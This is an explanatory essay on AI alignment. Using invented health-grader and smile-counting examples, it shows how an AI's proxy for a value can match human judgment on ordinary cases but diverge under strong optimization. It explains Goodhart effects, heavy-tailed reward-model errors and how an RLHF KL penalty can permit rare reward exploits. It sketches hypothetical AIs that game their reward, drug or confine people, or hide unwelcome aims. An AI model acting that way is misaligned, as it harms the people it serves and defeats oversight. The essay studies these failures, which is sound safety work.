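# How AI and Human Concepts of Value Diverge in Extreme and Unprecedented Cases

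## Agreement on ordinary cases, disagreement on rare ones

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns a word such as "health" or "happiness" from examples can use it as people do in every ordinary case but differently in cases nobody has encountered. The difference hardly matters while the system only answers questions about ordinary life. It matters much more when someone asks the system to produce as much health or happiness as it can, because searching for the best possible outcome tends to lead to unusual cases. This is an ongoing concern in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to.

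Even if an AI sincerely wants people to be healthy, what it does depends on its concept of health. A concept here is whatever a person or a model uses to sort cases under a word, or to rank them by how well the word fits. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) mention a user who asks about health and means "vitality and joy", where an assistant might understand "longevity optimization". They argue that values written as plain text have no structure that would settle which reading applies in a new situation.

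Developers do write values down in this way. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user". They expect its reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because it learned from human text. That seems reasonable for the conversations most users have, but it is harder to say how far beyond them it holds. A small numerical example illustrates the difficulty.

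### Two graders of health

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what health is. Boorse (1977) argues in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* that health is freedom from disease, which he defines as an internal state that reduces some bodily function below the level typical of the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, Lennart Nordenfelt instead considers a person healthy if she can satisfy her "vital goals", the goals she must reach to be at least minimally happy. The World Health Organization's 1948 constitution sets a higher standard than either by defining health as complete physical, mental and social well-being.

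Two hypothetical graders, each based loosely on one of the first two views, score patients on the same two measurements. These are freedom from disease (F) and ability to act (A), each on a scale from 0 to 10. The disease grader computes 0.8F + 0.2A, and the ability grader computes 0.2F + 0.8A. Here are their scores for six invented patients.

| Patient | F | A | Disease grader | Ability grader |
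|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner with no complaints | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Office worker with hay fever | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Retired teacher with controlled high blood pressure | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Builder with chronic back pain | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Student in bed with pneumonia | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Patient with advanced heart failure | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The two scores never differ by more than 0.3 points. Both graders put the six patients in the same order, so they agree on which patient is healthier in all fifteen possible pairs.

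The formulas weight F and A quite differently, but they agree on these patients because each patient's F and A are close. The difference between the formulas is 0.6 × (F − A). In ordinary life, disease is a large part of what stops people from doing things, so F and A rise and fall together. Here they are never more than half a point apart, so the two results differ by at most 0.3 points.

In a seventh case, a clinic keeps a person sedated in a sterile room, free of all disease, for 200 years. F is 10 and A is 0. The disease grader gives each year a score of 8.0, and the ability grader gives it 2.0.

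An AI that maximizes health must also account for time, so suppose it adds up each person's yearly scores. The sedated person's total is 1,600 points under the disease grader and 400 under the ability grader. The runner's total is 855 under both, if she somehow stays at 9.5 every year until she dies at 90. The sedated life therefore contains nearly twice as much health as the runner's under the disease grader, but less than half as much under the ability grader.

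Boorse's definition would probably not count the sedated person as healthy, since permanent sedation keeps several functions far below their typical level. None of this refutes his theory, because the disease grader is a cruder version of it. The grader resembles what a learner might pick up from hospital records that contain many diagnoses but no one who is both free of disease and permanently unconscious.

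Most people would agree with the ability grader about the clinic. If an AI works to raise the disease grader's score anyway, that score is a proxy, which is a standard the AI optimizes in place of the value the standard is meant to capture. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of people who care about health and measure their step count. A proxy can leave out some of what matters, as step count does. It can also include the right things in the wrong proportions, or measure something that only tends to accompany the value. The disease grader has the proportions wrong, because it gives the ability to act a quarter of the weight it gives freedom from disease.

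Present-day AI is often trained with a similar kind of grader. Developers cannot have a person judge every response a system produces during training, so they often build a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score responses, and use its scores to train other models. The reward model can score any response, even though the people who supplied the preferences judged only a limited set.

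### Extreme cases and unprecedented cases

The training distribution is the range of cases a system learned from and how often each kind occurred. Here, the first six patients represent it, and a case unlike them is off-distribution. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe how a system can acquire a goal that works well in training situations and badly in novel ones, and they stress that this can happen even when the designers specified the task correctly.

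The sedated person is off-distribution in two respects. First, the case is extreme, meaning that it scores far higher or lower on some quantity than the cases from which the concept was learned. Here the quantity is length, and two hundred years is far outside the familiar range. Second, the case is unprecedented, meaning that it is of a kind absent from the examples, whether or not it scores high on anything. None of the six patients comes close to combining perfect freedom from disease with no ability to do anything.

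Either property can occur without the other. Suppose a woman works, travels and climbs hills for 200 years at the runner's level of health. Her case is extreme, but both graders give her 1,900 points and have nothing to argue about. Suppose instead that a healthy volunteer spends one week under sedation. A week is short, and an F of 10 is only half a point above the runner's. Yet the graders score that week at yearly rates of 8.0 and 2.0, as far apart as they were over the clinic. So in this example the unfamiliar combination creates the disagreement and the extreme duration enlarges it, from 6 points over one year to 1,200 over two centuries. (Extremity can also separate two graders without any help from novelty if the quantities they measure are imperfectly correlated, a pattern known as tails coming apart.)

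An engineer can guard against some extreme cases by checking whether any measurement lies outside the range seen in training. But this check can miss an unprecedented case, even when each measurement is within that range. For example, a person under lighter sedation might have an F of 9.5 and an A of 2. The table above includes both values, 9.5 for the runner and 2 for the patient with heart failure, but the combination is new. The graders give this case 8.0 and 3.5.

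### Why selection by score differs from random sampling

Lifelong sedation is so rare that, for many purposes, a grader's mistake about it would not matter. A grader that is wrong about one case in a million is very good if the cases arrive at random.

An optimizer is any process that searches through options and picks those that score highest by some standard, so the cases it selects are not random. A doctor choosing among four treatments is a weak optimizer, and a program comparing millions of plans is a stronger one. The simplest version to analyse is best-of-n sampling, which draws n candidates, scores each one by a proxy, and keeps the top scorer. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this method to study the effects of optimizing a proxy.

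Suppose an AI chooses plans of care this way, using the disease grader's lifetime total as its standard. Suppose also that one plan in a million keeps the patient sedated for a 200-year life, and that no other plan keeps anyone alive past 100, because an active life exposes people to infection, accident and wear. An active life then earns at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 points, against 1,600 for sedation, so the AI picks a sedation plan whenever the draw contains one. The chance of at least one sedation plan among n plans is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

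| Plans compared | Chance that the winner is a sedation plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Every row uses the same pool of plans and the same grader. Only the amount of searching changes, and as it increases, a one-in-a-million oddity becomes the usual result.

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 plans at random from the same pool and compares the two graders' scores. There is a 99.9% chance that the sample will contain no sedation plan and the auditor will report that the graders rarely disagree by much. That is accurate for the pool as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the graders agree on the winning plan, which is the one the patients will live under.

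The search does not favor a case just because it is rare. Imagine a person riddled with disease who can still do everything she wants, with an F of 0 and an A of 10. The graders disagree about her just as sharply, at 2.0 and 8.0, but an AI following the disease grader has no reason to produce such a case, because it undervalues her. Undervaluing her is a different kind of fault, since it may lead the AI to pass over good outcomes. The dangerous disagreements are those in which the AI's standard gives too high a score. In *Goodhart's Curse*, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that strong optimization of a proxy selects for exactly these upward errors, even without ill will, because an overrated option is more likely to rank first.

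He illustrates this with an auction in which an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus some random error. The average bid is right, but the winning bid is probably too high because bidders who guessed too low do not win, and the winner's error tends to grow with the number of bidders. Unlike the random errors in the auction, the disease grader's error is built into its weights, but picking the maximum favours inflated scores whatever the source of the error.

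The preference for sedation depends heavily on the assumption that activity shortens life. If the AI could give people 200 active years at the runner's level, that plan would earn 1,900 points and beat sedation, and both graders would welcome it. A flawed proxy does harm when the highest-scoring available option is one people would not want, so the harm depends on what options exist as well as on the flaw.

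### Why honesty does not remove the problem

When the AI with the disease grader says "I want people to be healthy," it is telling the truth. The listener thinks of vaccines, the student getting over pneumonia, and the builder's back. The AI's concept of health fits all of these, and the AI will try to cure the pneumonia. But the listener wrongly infers that the two of them would also agree about cases the listener hasn't thought of.

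Asking the AI questions exposes the difference only if someone thinks of a case where it matters. Each honest answer about an ordinary patient makes the listener more confident, though none of these answers is about the clinic. If the listener asks about 200 years of sedation, an honest AI will say that it rates this very highly, and the listener will see the difference. But the AI may be searching through millions of plans that nobody has thought to ask about.

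The AI might volunteer the difference if it understood what people mean by "healthy", compared that with its own standard and noticed the mismatch. Today's language models do understand a great deal of what people mean. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), Nate Soares points out that GPT-4 could already explain why filling isolated people with opioids should not count as making them happy. He worries that training can produce a system that has this understanding but acts on a different concept of happiness. Such a system may be unable to inspect the standard it acts on. Even if it can, a rule against saying false things does not require it to mention a mismatch nobody asked about.

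Soares also distinguishes this failure from a similar one. One imagined AI cares about "making people happy". Early on it tells jokes, buys flowers and listens to people's troubles, but when it becomes more capable it locks everyone in guarded cells and drugs them. A second AI behaves just as pleasantly at first, but only because a mixture of other drives happened to balance, and it later spends its resources on things unrelated to happiness. Only the first AI could sincerely say that it wants to make people happy. A third case is an AI that knows its aims are unwelcome and conceals them, where honesty would help a great deal.

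People face a milder version of this problem with one another. Scott Alexander, in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), suggests that two people might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never find out that their concepts differ. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or a brief stage in a rabbit's existence, and the pointing is consistent with all three. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the story to argue that fluent use of a word is weak evidence of a shared concept. It also argues that people can usually trust each other's words because they have similar bodies, cultures and experiences. Two people can buy apples together even if one thinks of apples as red and sweet and the other as green and tart.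 An AI shares less of that background, so its fluency is weaker evidence that it shares our concepts.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives two reasons for more optimism in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. The first is that current systems begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them many human-like concepts early on. The second is that a concept can be good enough without matching ours everywhere. A program that sorts cat pictures doesn't need to agree with people about every conceivable image, only about enough of the images it meets. For an AI that optimizes, however, the cases it meets depend on how widely it searches. If it judges plans by the disease grader, an AI that compares a hundred plans at a time will choose sedation about once in ten thousand decisions, while one that compares ten million will choose it nearly every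 time.

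## The statistics of extreme cases

The harm from a wide search depends on the pattern of the proxy's errors. The mildest pattern appears whenever two measures correlate imperfectly, even without a strange plan like the sedation clinic.

*Why the tails come apart* (Gregory Lewis, 2014) collects everyday examples of two quantities that rise together across a population, even though the top scorer on one is seldom the top scorer on the other. The average player in the National Basketball Association is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, so height plainly helps, yet many thousands of taller American men do not play in the league. Similarly, the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best players of their time.

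One explanation is that too much of a good thing does harm, as when a very tall player loses agility. Lewis grants that such trade-offs are common but doubts that every pair of correlated quantities has one. He instead points to the shape of a scatter plot. When two correlated quantities are plotted against each other, the points usually fill a tilted ellipse, which is narrower when the correlation is stronger. The ellipse has rounded ends, so its rightmost point is not its highest. With only a few cases, the rounded edges may be empty, and one case can rank highest on both measures. A stronger correlation therefore takes a larger sample before different cases rank highest on each.

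He also gives a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, two independent traits that each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose 10 people have an intelligence 4 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the mean, and about 500 people are 3 above it. Because the traits are independent, we can treat each group as a random sample for conscientiousness. The most conscientious of 10 random people is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to the tables in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For 500 people the figure is about 3.04. Adding the two traits gives 4 + 1.54 = 5.54 for the richest of the 10 and 3 + 3.04 = 6.04 for the richest of the 500. The smarter group is richer on average, but the richest person probably comes from the larger group.

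The post contains a mistake that affects its numbers. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and its square, R², is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. If you write each quantity as a list of deviations from its mean and treat the lists as arrows in space, the cosine of the angle between the arrows is r. Lewis takes it to be R², so he pairs an R² of 0.5 with an angle of sixty degrees and concludes that someone at +4 on one measure will average only +2 on the other. Those figures belong to an r of 0.5. When R² is 0.5, r is 0.71, the angle is forty-five degrees, and the average is +2.83, a level that about one person in 430 reaches, rather than one in 44. R² is also 0.5 in the toy model, where intelligence accounts for exactly half the variation in wealth. The two measures still diverge at the extremes, but less than the post suggests.

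### What the normal distribution predicts

The same reasoning tells us what an optimizer gets when it ranks options by an imperfect proxy. Let V be an option's true value and U its proxy score, and rescale both to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of U. The variance of the right-hand side is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, as it should be, and its correlation with U is ρ. Now fix the proxy score at u. The first term becomes ρu and the second averages zero, so the option's expected value is ρu, with a spread of √(1 − ρ²) around it. This agrees with the ellipse, whose rightmost point, at a distance k from the center, has a height of ρk.

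If ρ = 0.9, an option's true value averages 0.9 times its proxy score, with a standard deviation of 0.44. In *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) approximate the expected maximum of n standard normal draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for n up to 100 million. With a million options, the expected top proxy score is therefore about 4.87, and the expected true value of the option with that score is 0.9 × 4.87 = 4.38.

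An optimizer that selected on value directly would average 4.87, so using the imperfect proxy loses about a tenth of the possible gain. Only about six of the million options are worth more than 4.38.

| Options compared | Winner's proxy score | Winner's expected value, ρ = 0.9 | Winner's expected value, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 |
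| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 4.38 | 2.43 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.69 | 5.13 | 2.85 |

Value rises in every row, even with the much weaker proxy. The gap between score and value also grows, since it equals (1 − ρ)u, so anyone who takes the winning score at face value will be disappointed. But the highest-scoring option still has the highest expected value. Lewis similarly concludes that the charity with the best estimate is probably not the best charity, but that nobody can name a better choice.

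Scott Alexander later used this pattern, in which correlated measures diverge at their extremes, as a metaphor for how different concepts of happiness, or of morality, diverge. Taken literally, the normal model predicts only a mild divergence, which causes some loss but not disaster. Anything worse requires a further cause.

### Four ways a proxy fails

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Goodhart's law now covers any measure that stops tracking its target under optimization. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

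The regressional effect is the pattern Lewis described, and the winning bid in Yudkowsky's auction is another instance of it. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable because it occurs with every inexact measure.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) recommends correcting for this with a Bayesian estimate, which combines the score with what one already knows about typical values. In its example, values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a faulty measurement adds or subtracts 10 at even odds. Suppose option A reads 10.2 and option B reads −8. A naive optimizer picks A. But a reading near 10 almost certainly means a value near 0 with 10 added, so A is worth about 0.2, while B is worth about 2 because its reading almost certainly had 10 subtracted. The correction improves both the estimates and the choice in this example, but often it improves only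 the estimates, as in the table above, where multiplying every score by 0.9 leaves the ranking unchanged.

The extremal effect is more dangerous than the regressional effect. It occurs when a high score lies in a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional error to interpolation and extremal error to extrapolation. Regressional error lies within the familiar range and is easy to anticipate, while extremal error can stay invisible under weak optimization and then appear suddenly.

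Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal effect into two kinds. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the learned relationship is a simplification that works within the observed range. As an invented example, suppose the benefit of exercising h hours a day is 2h − 0.05h³ points, and a learner has data only on people who exercise for up to one hour. Within that range the cubic term subtracts at most 0.05 points, so the straight line 2h fits almost perfectly. An optimizer that uses the line and can prescribe up to ten hours will prescribe ten. The line predicts a benefit of 20 points, but the true figure is −30. The true optimum is about 3.7 hours.

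The other extremal case is a change of regime, in which the learned relationship is exactly right up to some point and a different one applies beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of height and wind speed, whose relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A better model of the observed data can correct the exercise line, because the cubic term has a small effect even below one hour, but it cannot reveal a change of regime that has no effect within the observed range.

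The other two mechanisms depend on someone intervening on the measure or exploiting it. In the causal effect, an intervention raises the proxy without advancing the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores and the students learn nothing more. In the adversarial effect, other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends. In the standard example, which is historically doubtful, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred them. Demski and Garrabrant add that an adversary can also arise from within, since a large enough search may turn up options that themselves pursue other goals.

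They also suggest that the effects appear in a rough order as optimization gets stronger, with regressional effects first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If that is right, a proxy that works under weak optimization could still fail under stronger optimization, when the later effects appear.

### Heavy and light tails

Even the regressional effect can be much worse than the normal model predicts. The proxy can be written as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error, assumed for now to be independent of V. Whether hard optimization keeps increasing V then depends on the tail of X, or how quickly the probability of a large error falls as the error grows.

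A quantity is heavy-tailed if its large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. For example, an error might exceed x with probability 1/x³. An error above 10 is then only eight times less likely than an error above 5. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it is about forty million billion times less likely.

This changes how extreme totals come about. Suppose two independent quantities add up to 20. If both are normal, a split of 10 and 10 is far more likely than 20 and 0, because each further step from the mean reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. If both follow the 1/x³ law, a split of 19 and 1 is about 770 times as likely as 10 and 10. So when value and error both have light tails, an option with a very high score tends to have both a good value and an error in its favor. If only the error has a heavy tail, an enormous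 score almost always comes from an enormous error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both halves of this contrast. They model optimization as keeping only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value of the remaining options rises without limit as t rises. If the error has a suitably regular heavy tail, and value's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t, average value instead approaches what it was before any selection, because the high scores come almost entirely from error.

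A small calculation illustrates this. Suppose half of all options are worth +1 and half are worth −1. The error has a standard deviation of 0.87 in two versions of the calculation, but in one it follows the 1/x³ law and is never below 1, while in the other it is normal.

| Share of options kept | Good options among them, normal error | Good options among them, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 86% | 96% |
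| 7% | 99.75% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 99.99% | 65% |
| One in a million | over 99.999% | 51.5% |

Moderate selection works better with heavy-tailed error than with normal error. Keeping about half the options removes nearly all the bad ones. But when only one in a million is kept, a surviving option is only slightly more likely to be good than bad. To reach a threshold of 100, a good option needs an error of at least 99 and a bad one needs at least 101, and under the 1/x³ law those are almost equally likely.

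The right-hand column never falls below 50%, and this holds for independent error in general. Heavy tails alone can remove all the benefit of optimizing, but they can't make the result worse than a random pick, because a better option always needs a smaller error in its favor to pass a threshold.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a different quantity, the correlation between proxy and goal among the options that already score highest. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to zero, so that further optimization is useless, and strong when it becomes negative, so that further optimization loses some of what earlier optimization gained.

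Even when error is independent of value, score and value can be negatively correlated among the options that pass a cutoff, so that a higher score suggests a lower value. Suppose true value runs from 0 to 1 and only options scoring above 10 pass. A worthless option then needs an error of at least 10, while an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9. Under one of their power laws, errors above a given minimum exceed it by two thirds of that minimum on average. The worthless options that pass therefore have an average score of 16.7, compared with 16.0 for those worth 1.

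When the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, the average excess over the minimum is the same however large the minimum is, so score and value become unrelated. With normal errors, the excess shrinks as the minimum grows, so the correlation between score and value stays positive but falls very slowly towards zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as a very weak form of Goodhart's law, although expected value in the normal case never stops rising, as the earlier table shows.

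They also work out a rough limit on how selective one should be when errors follow a power law and the goal is bounded. With a proxy whose correlation is 0.9, one should keep at least about half the options. A correlation of 0.99 allows keeping just the top 14%, and keeping just the top 1% requires 0.99995. With normal errors and the same correlation of 0.9, picking the single best of a million options lost only a tenth of the gain. Correlation alone is therefore of little use in judging how hard one can safely optimize.

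The tail of the goal matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when goal and error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the top options, where its correlation with the goal approaches 1. When the error has the heavier tail, the proxy may start to fail only under strong selection, which in one of their examples means about one option in four million. Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, advises against optimizing too hard when error is heavy-tailed, but says one can go "full speed ahead" when it is light-tailed. That advice holds only as long as error and value are independent.

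### When error depends on value

In the clinic example, if we take the ability grader's score as the true value, the disease grader scores the runner correctly and overrates the sedated person by 6 points a year. Its errors are largest for people who can do almost nothing, so they do not resemble independent noise.

Once errors can depend on value, a light tail no longer guarantees success. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which value follows a standard normal distribution. Options worth between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a variance of 4, and all other options have no error. The proxy is unbiased at every level of value, and no tail is heavy. To score 8, an option with no error must be worth 8, which happens less than once in a thousand trillion draws. An option worth between −1 and 1 can reach the same score with an error of about 7, which is far more common. Nearly all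 the top-scoring options are therefore worth between −1 and 1 and have large positive errors.

Kwa and colleagues state that the expected value of the selected options tends to 0 as the threshold rises. Working through the example gives 1 instead, because options near the top of the mediocre range need slightly less luck than the others to pass the threshold. Their point still holds, since however hard one optimizes, the expected value levels off at 1, which about one random option in six exceeds.

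When the error depends on the true value, selecting on the proxy can also do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of value, but a heavier tail the worse the option is. As the threshold rises, selecting on the proxy favours the options with the heaviest error tails, which are the worst ones. Because value has no lower limit in this example, the average value of the selected options falls towards minus infinity. Checking only the mean and variance of the error, even separately for good and bad options, would not reveal the problem.

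Their simulation of a recommendation system is closer to practice. A user's tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown before, and a company compares recommendation algorithms using a model of the user that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the company's measure and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that ranked first on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available algorithm would have reached 56,539. This is a toy simulation, and they say it is not compelling evidence about real systems. But it shows that a plausible mistake about people can lead a company to choose a nearly worthless algorithm, even when its measure correlates well with true satisfaction.

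In 2025 Majka and El-Mhamdi extended the general theory to errors that depend on the goal. They find that when goal and error both have light tails, this dependence does not change the type of Goodhart effect. When the goal has a light tail and the error a heavy one, they give an example where the pace of over-optimization depends on how heavy the error's tail is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) builds on this work.

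The result for light tails is less reassuring than it sounds, because these types describe the correlation among top scorers, and the level of value matters more for safety. In the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the correlation falls towards zero much as it does with independent normal errors, but value stops rising, whereas with independent normal errors it would have kept rising. The level of value depends on where the large errors fall, which can't be inferred from the tail of the overall error distribution.

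### Why a penalty on change can fail

Developers already try to keep optimization within bounds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, they train a base model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, and they penalize it for moving away from its starting point. The training objective is average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the base model will also stay where the reward model is accurate.

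If the base model assigns probability Q to a response and the trained model assigns it probability P, the KL divergence is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all responses, measured in nats. Suppose the base model assigns two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats.

Now suppose the base model produces a response once in a billion times and the trained model produces it once in a hundred. For rare responses the penalty is roughly P × ln(P/Q), where P is the trained model's probability and Q is the base model's. Here that is 0.01 × ln(10,000,000), or 0.16 nats. The response has become ten million times more likely, but the penalty is less than half the penalty for tilting the coin, because the logarithm grows slowly and is multiplied by the small probability that the trained model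 uses the response.

Kwa and colleagues build their main result on this weakness. Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base model. The trained model nearly always behaves exactly like the base model, but with probability 10/t it gives a response whose error exceeds t. This adds at least 10 points to the average reward, since (10/t) × t = 10. The penalty depends on t.

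| Size of the error, at least | How often the trained model produces it | How often the base model does | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10⁹ | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10²⁷ | 0.0000004 |

The gain stays above 10 points while the penalty shrinks towards zero. The same is true of a gain of 1,000 points or any other number. No setting of β prevents this, because any fixed multiple of a vanishing penalty also vanishes. If true value has a light tail, a model this close to the base model cannot be much more useful than the base model.

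The calculation also shows why the exponential curve is the dividing line. Let q be the probability that the base model's error exceeds t. The penalty is then roughly (10/t) × ln(1/q). If q falls exponentially as t grows, ln(1/q) grows in proportion to t, and the penalty levels off. If q falls more slowly, the penalty goes to zero. For a normal error, ln(1/q) grows with the square of t, so the penalty keeps rising with t. Improving a large share of responses a little then raises reward with a smaller penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and value are independent and both have light tails, relaxing the penalty lets value rise without limit.

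Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed failure "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that all the benefit of training is lost, not that a catastrophe occurs in the world. Heavy tails don't make this failure certain. The policies in the table show that a model can earn enormous reward without improving, but training might find other policies that earn high reward and are more useful. Kwa and colleagues think failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence near a fixed target. A model can then earn more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary responses slip.

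"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models for heavy tails, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's rewards for random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's rewards for Llama's text. Starling's rewards for random text were harder to classify.

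Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling would reward highly. The best one scored about 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model that used that sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search therefore did not find a low-divergence exploit like the one in the table.

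This result is moderately good news, but it covers only two models, both small by today's standards. It is also hard to reconcile with earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, which found that optimizing a reward model too hard makes responses worse. That should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, though they allow that a better search might still find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had them.

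Developers can rule out heavy-tailed reward by capping it, which often works well in video games. But a cap can be a mistake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one. A cap also doesn't fix errors that depend on value. For example, the disease grader never gives a year of life more than 10 points, but its scores still favor sedation.

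### Options of a new kind

All these results assume a fixed pool of options with a fixed distribution of errors. The optimizer can draw from the pool or shift its probabilities, but it can't add to it. Capable AI systems, however, create new options when they invent a drug or a machine, and the errors for those options need not follow the old distribution. This is the purest form of the extremal effect, and a theory about the tail of one distribution doesn't cover it.

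Even when the pool of options is fixed, a sample used to estimate the tail can miss a new kind of option, just as the auditor's random sample would probably miss the sedation plans. The 16,000 sequences written by Llama could likewise miss a one-in-a-million group with far larger errors. A directed search can find rarer cases than sampling can, but Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences in their search at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰, which is too many for any search to cover.

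Maier and colleagues argue that because nobody can write down what people truly want as a formula, nobody can know the tail of the distribution of differences between that goal and the proxy. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimization will start to do harm. They consider a strong Goodhart effect the plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a principled limit on how far developers optimize it.

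The premise about ignorance is hard to dispute, but the claim about the default needs more support. Not knowing a tail's shape is no evidence that it is heavy, and the only measurements described here are weak evidence that tails are light. The theorems also cover only particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. Their better argument is that a proxy for something as complicated as human preferences leaves many aspects of the world unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. This argument concerns which options exist and what they are like, and it would hold even if every error measured so far had a light tail.

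Suppose a hospital in 1900 had known the exact distribution of a health measure's errors across every plan of care then available. It could have calculated how much to trust the highest-scoring of a million such plans. But the calculation would not have helped it judge a plan to keep someone on a ventilator for decades, because no such plan existed in 1900.

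## Why the highest-scoring solution is often a strange one

We can often predict what an objective's highest-scoring option will look like from the form of the objective, even when that option does not exist yet and error statistics tell us little about it. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky uses that term for the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be a strange extreme that people would hardly count as an instance of the goal. Someone has an ordinary outcome in mind and writes or trains a scoring rule that rates such outcomes highly. An AI then searches for the option that scores highest under the rule, which is not the kind of outcome the person had in mind.

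This is worse than ambiguity because a maximizer always picks an extreme outcome, whereas an AI with ambiguous instructions might pick any outcome that fits them, including a normal one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a wider class of failures, which he called perverse instantiation, where an AI satisfies its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published a summary with several of his examples. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI with the goal of making people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centers. Yudkowsky's term adds an explanation of why a search would find such solutions.

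### Counting smiles

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. What they learned would then become the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with those values might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

An AI that scores a point for each smiling face it makes would score highest by making the faces microscopic. Suppose it has one cubic meter of material, and each face uses up a cube as wide as the face. Halving the width of the faces would let it make eight times as many.

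| Width of each face | Faces from one cubic meter |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1,000 |
| 1 cm | 1,000,000 |
| 1 mm | 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.001 mm | 10¹⁸ |

Halving the width of each face gives eight times as many faces. Maximizing the count therefore leads to the smallest face that fits the AI's concept of a smile, even though width isn't part of the score. A concept learned from photographs might include very small faces, since a close-up of a tiny face can look just like a portrait of a large one.

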